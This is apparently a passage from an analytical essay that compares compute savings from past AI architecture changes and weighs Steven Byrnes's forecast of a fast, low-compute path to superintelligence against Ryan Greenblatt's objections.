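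K3's 2.5-fold gain is also unremarkable as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates of how fast better methods cut the compute needed for a given result, ranging from a halving every eight months to a fourfold cut every year. K3 came out twelve months after K2, so its gain is slightly below that range. The comparison is loose because Moonshot hasn't published how it measured the gain.

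| Change of design | Compute saved at equal quality |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks to vision transformers | 2 to 4 times |
| Dense to mixture of experts (K2-Horizon) | up to 7 times |
| Kimi K2 to K3, all changes together | 2.5 times |
| LSTM to transformer, small models | 7.9 times |
| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | about 77 times |

At a threefold improvement per year, a sevenfold saving is less than two years of normal progress. Only the switch from LSTMs to transformers stands out, and its large figure depends on an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. Even so, K3's number may understate what a new design could do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements lowered the loss more at larger amounts of compute. The MIT team goes further in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*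 and suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may mostly be compute scaling.

If that is right, a laboratory that can run tests on a huge cluster could find the next such design sooner than Google could have in 2017. But it would have to pay for those tests before it had much evidence, and that step has usually taken the most time.

### A paradigm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, does not think the next paradigm will need big clusters. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of algorithm to reach superintelligence.

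His evidence that one exists is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that a human-level system could train on a single gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than Google used for T5 in 2019.

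He then argues that once such a system does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away and will take at most about two years to reach. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, put the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes reasons that language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, which lets them improve quickly at first but limits how far they can go. A brain-like system couldn't become competent by imitation. Anything that would stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work, so nearly all the difficulty comes before it does anything impressive. He adds that the five years from the first large language models to GPT-4 included building data centres and training thousands of specialists, which the next paradigm could skip.

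Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the fullest reply in the comments. He makes four main points:

- Developers will have a weaker, less efficient version first, and will probably combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, he expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with the same ideas on a much bigger cluster.
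- A simple core doesn't mean a short project. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but getting to them took many years.
- Any paradigm can add imitation. If brains learn without much of it, developers could still give a brain-like system 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data, which would bring useful abilities earlier and make the later rise more gradual.
- AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Byrnes uses as his analogy, probably needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

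Another commenter argued that evolution only keeps changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps 20, and researchers could get stuck on each one. Someone replied that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, a copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered Greenblatt that adding imitation would probably hinder a brain-like learner, much as repeating sentences without understanding them would hinder a student.

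Another objection is that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, all in the table, roughly match the transformer without clearly passing it. This suggests to the commenter that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Byrnes could fairly answer that all three learn by predicting the same text, so they are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns differently.

### What the cases say about Byrnes and his critics

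AlexNet is the best precedent for Byrnes's view, since three people trained it on two gaming graphics cards and overtook the rest of their field. But banks had used convolutional networks to read cheques since the 1990s, so a weaker version of the kind Greenblatt describes already existed.

Most of the other designs were also first used as part of the dominant architecture of the time. Researchers added attention to a recurrent translation network three years before the transformer, mixture of experts was first placed between LSTM layers, and linear attention reached large models in hybrids. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) predicted that leading models would keep some layers that look up individual past tokens. Two days after the paper's first version appeared, Moonshot announced K3, which has 24 such layers out of 93, slightly above the predicted range. The pattern supports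 Greenblatt's view, at least for designs that developers can combine with a transformer.

The time from first matching the incumbent to a frontier-scale run is closer to Byrnes's two years. For the seven designs that clearly reached that scale, it was 0 months for AlexNet and ViT, about 12 for LSTMs, 18 for diffusion, 24 for Hyena, 35 for transformers and 59 for mixture of experts, with a median of 18. But a large budget is the only test for frontier scale here, and the figures leave out every design that matched the incumbent on something small and then stalled.

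Byrnes's estimate of person-years is harder to check. Jones's guess of $10 million for GPT-3's staff would buy about 33 person-years at $300,000 each. Ben Cottier found that such projects spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, which suggests nearer 10 person-years from a total of $49 million. So 30 person-years was roughly the labour behind one well-planned enlargement of an existing design. Mixture of experts needed four substantial Google projects between 2017 and 2021 to go from a working layer to GLaM. Byrnes could rightly say that his argument isn't about language models, but then no past case supports his number either.

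No past change of architecture has saved as much compute as Byrnes expects. The largest estimated saving is a factor of 352, which Gundlach's group extrapolated for the switch from LSTMs to transformers at 2023 budgets. His prediction requires a factor of about 1,000, from a system that would also be far more capable than GPT-4.

The disagreement about the scale at which the first working version will appear is more tractable. Greenblatt expects it at massive scale, where improving it further would require better algorithms or more chips than exist. If it instead appears in a small run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, the 300-fold increase in compute that he thinks AlphaZero may have needed would bring it to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice DeepSeek-V3's run and a small part of what the largest laboratories can already use. The record leans towards Byrnes on this point, because convolutional networks, LSTMs,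 diffusion and the transformer all proved useful in runs far smaller than the largest of their day.

The two sides' estimates in calendar time are closer than their language suggests. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1* expects the rise to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and doesn't rely on language models getting all the way. That overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.
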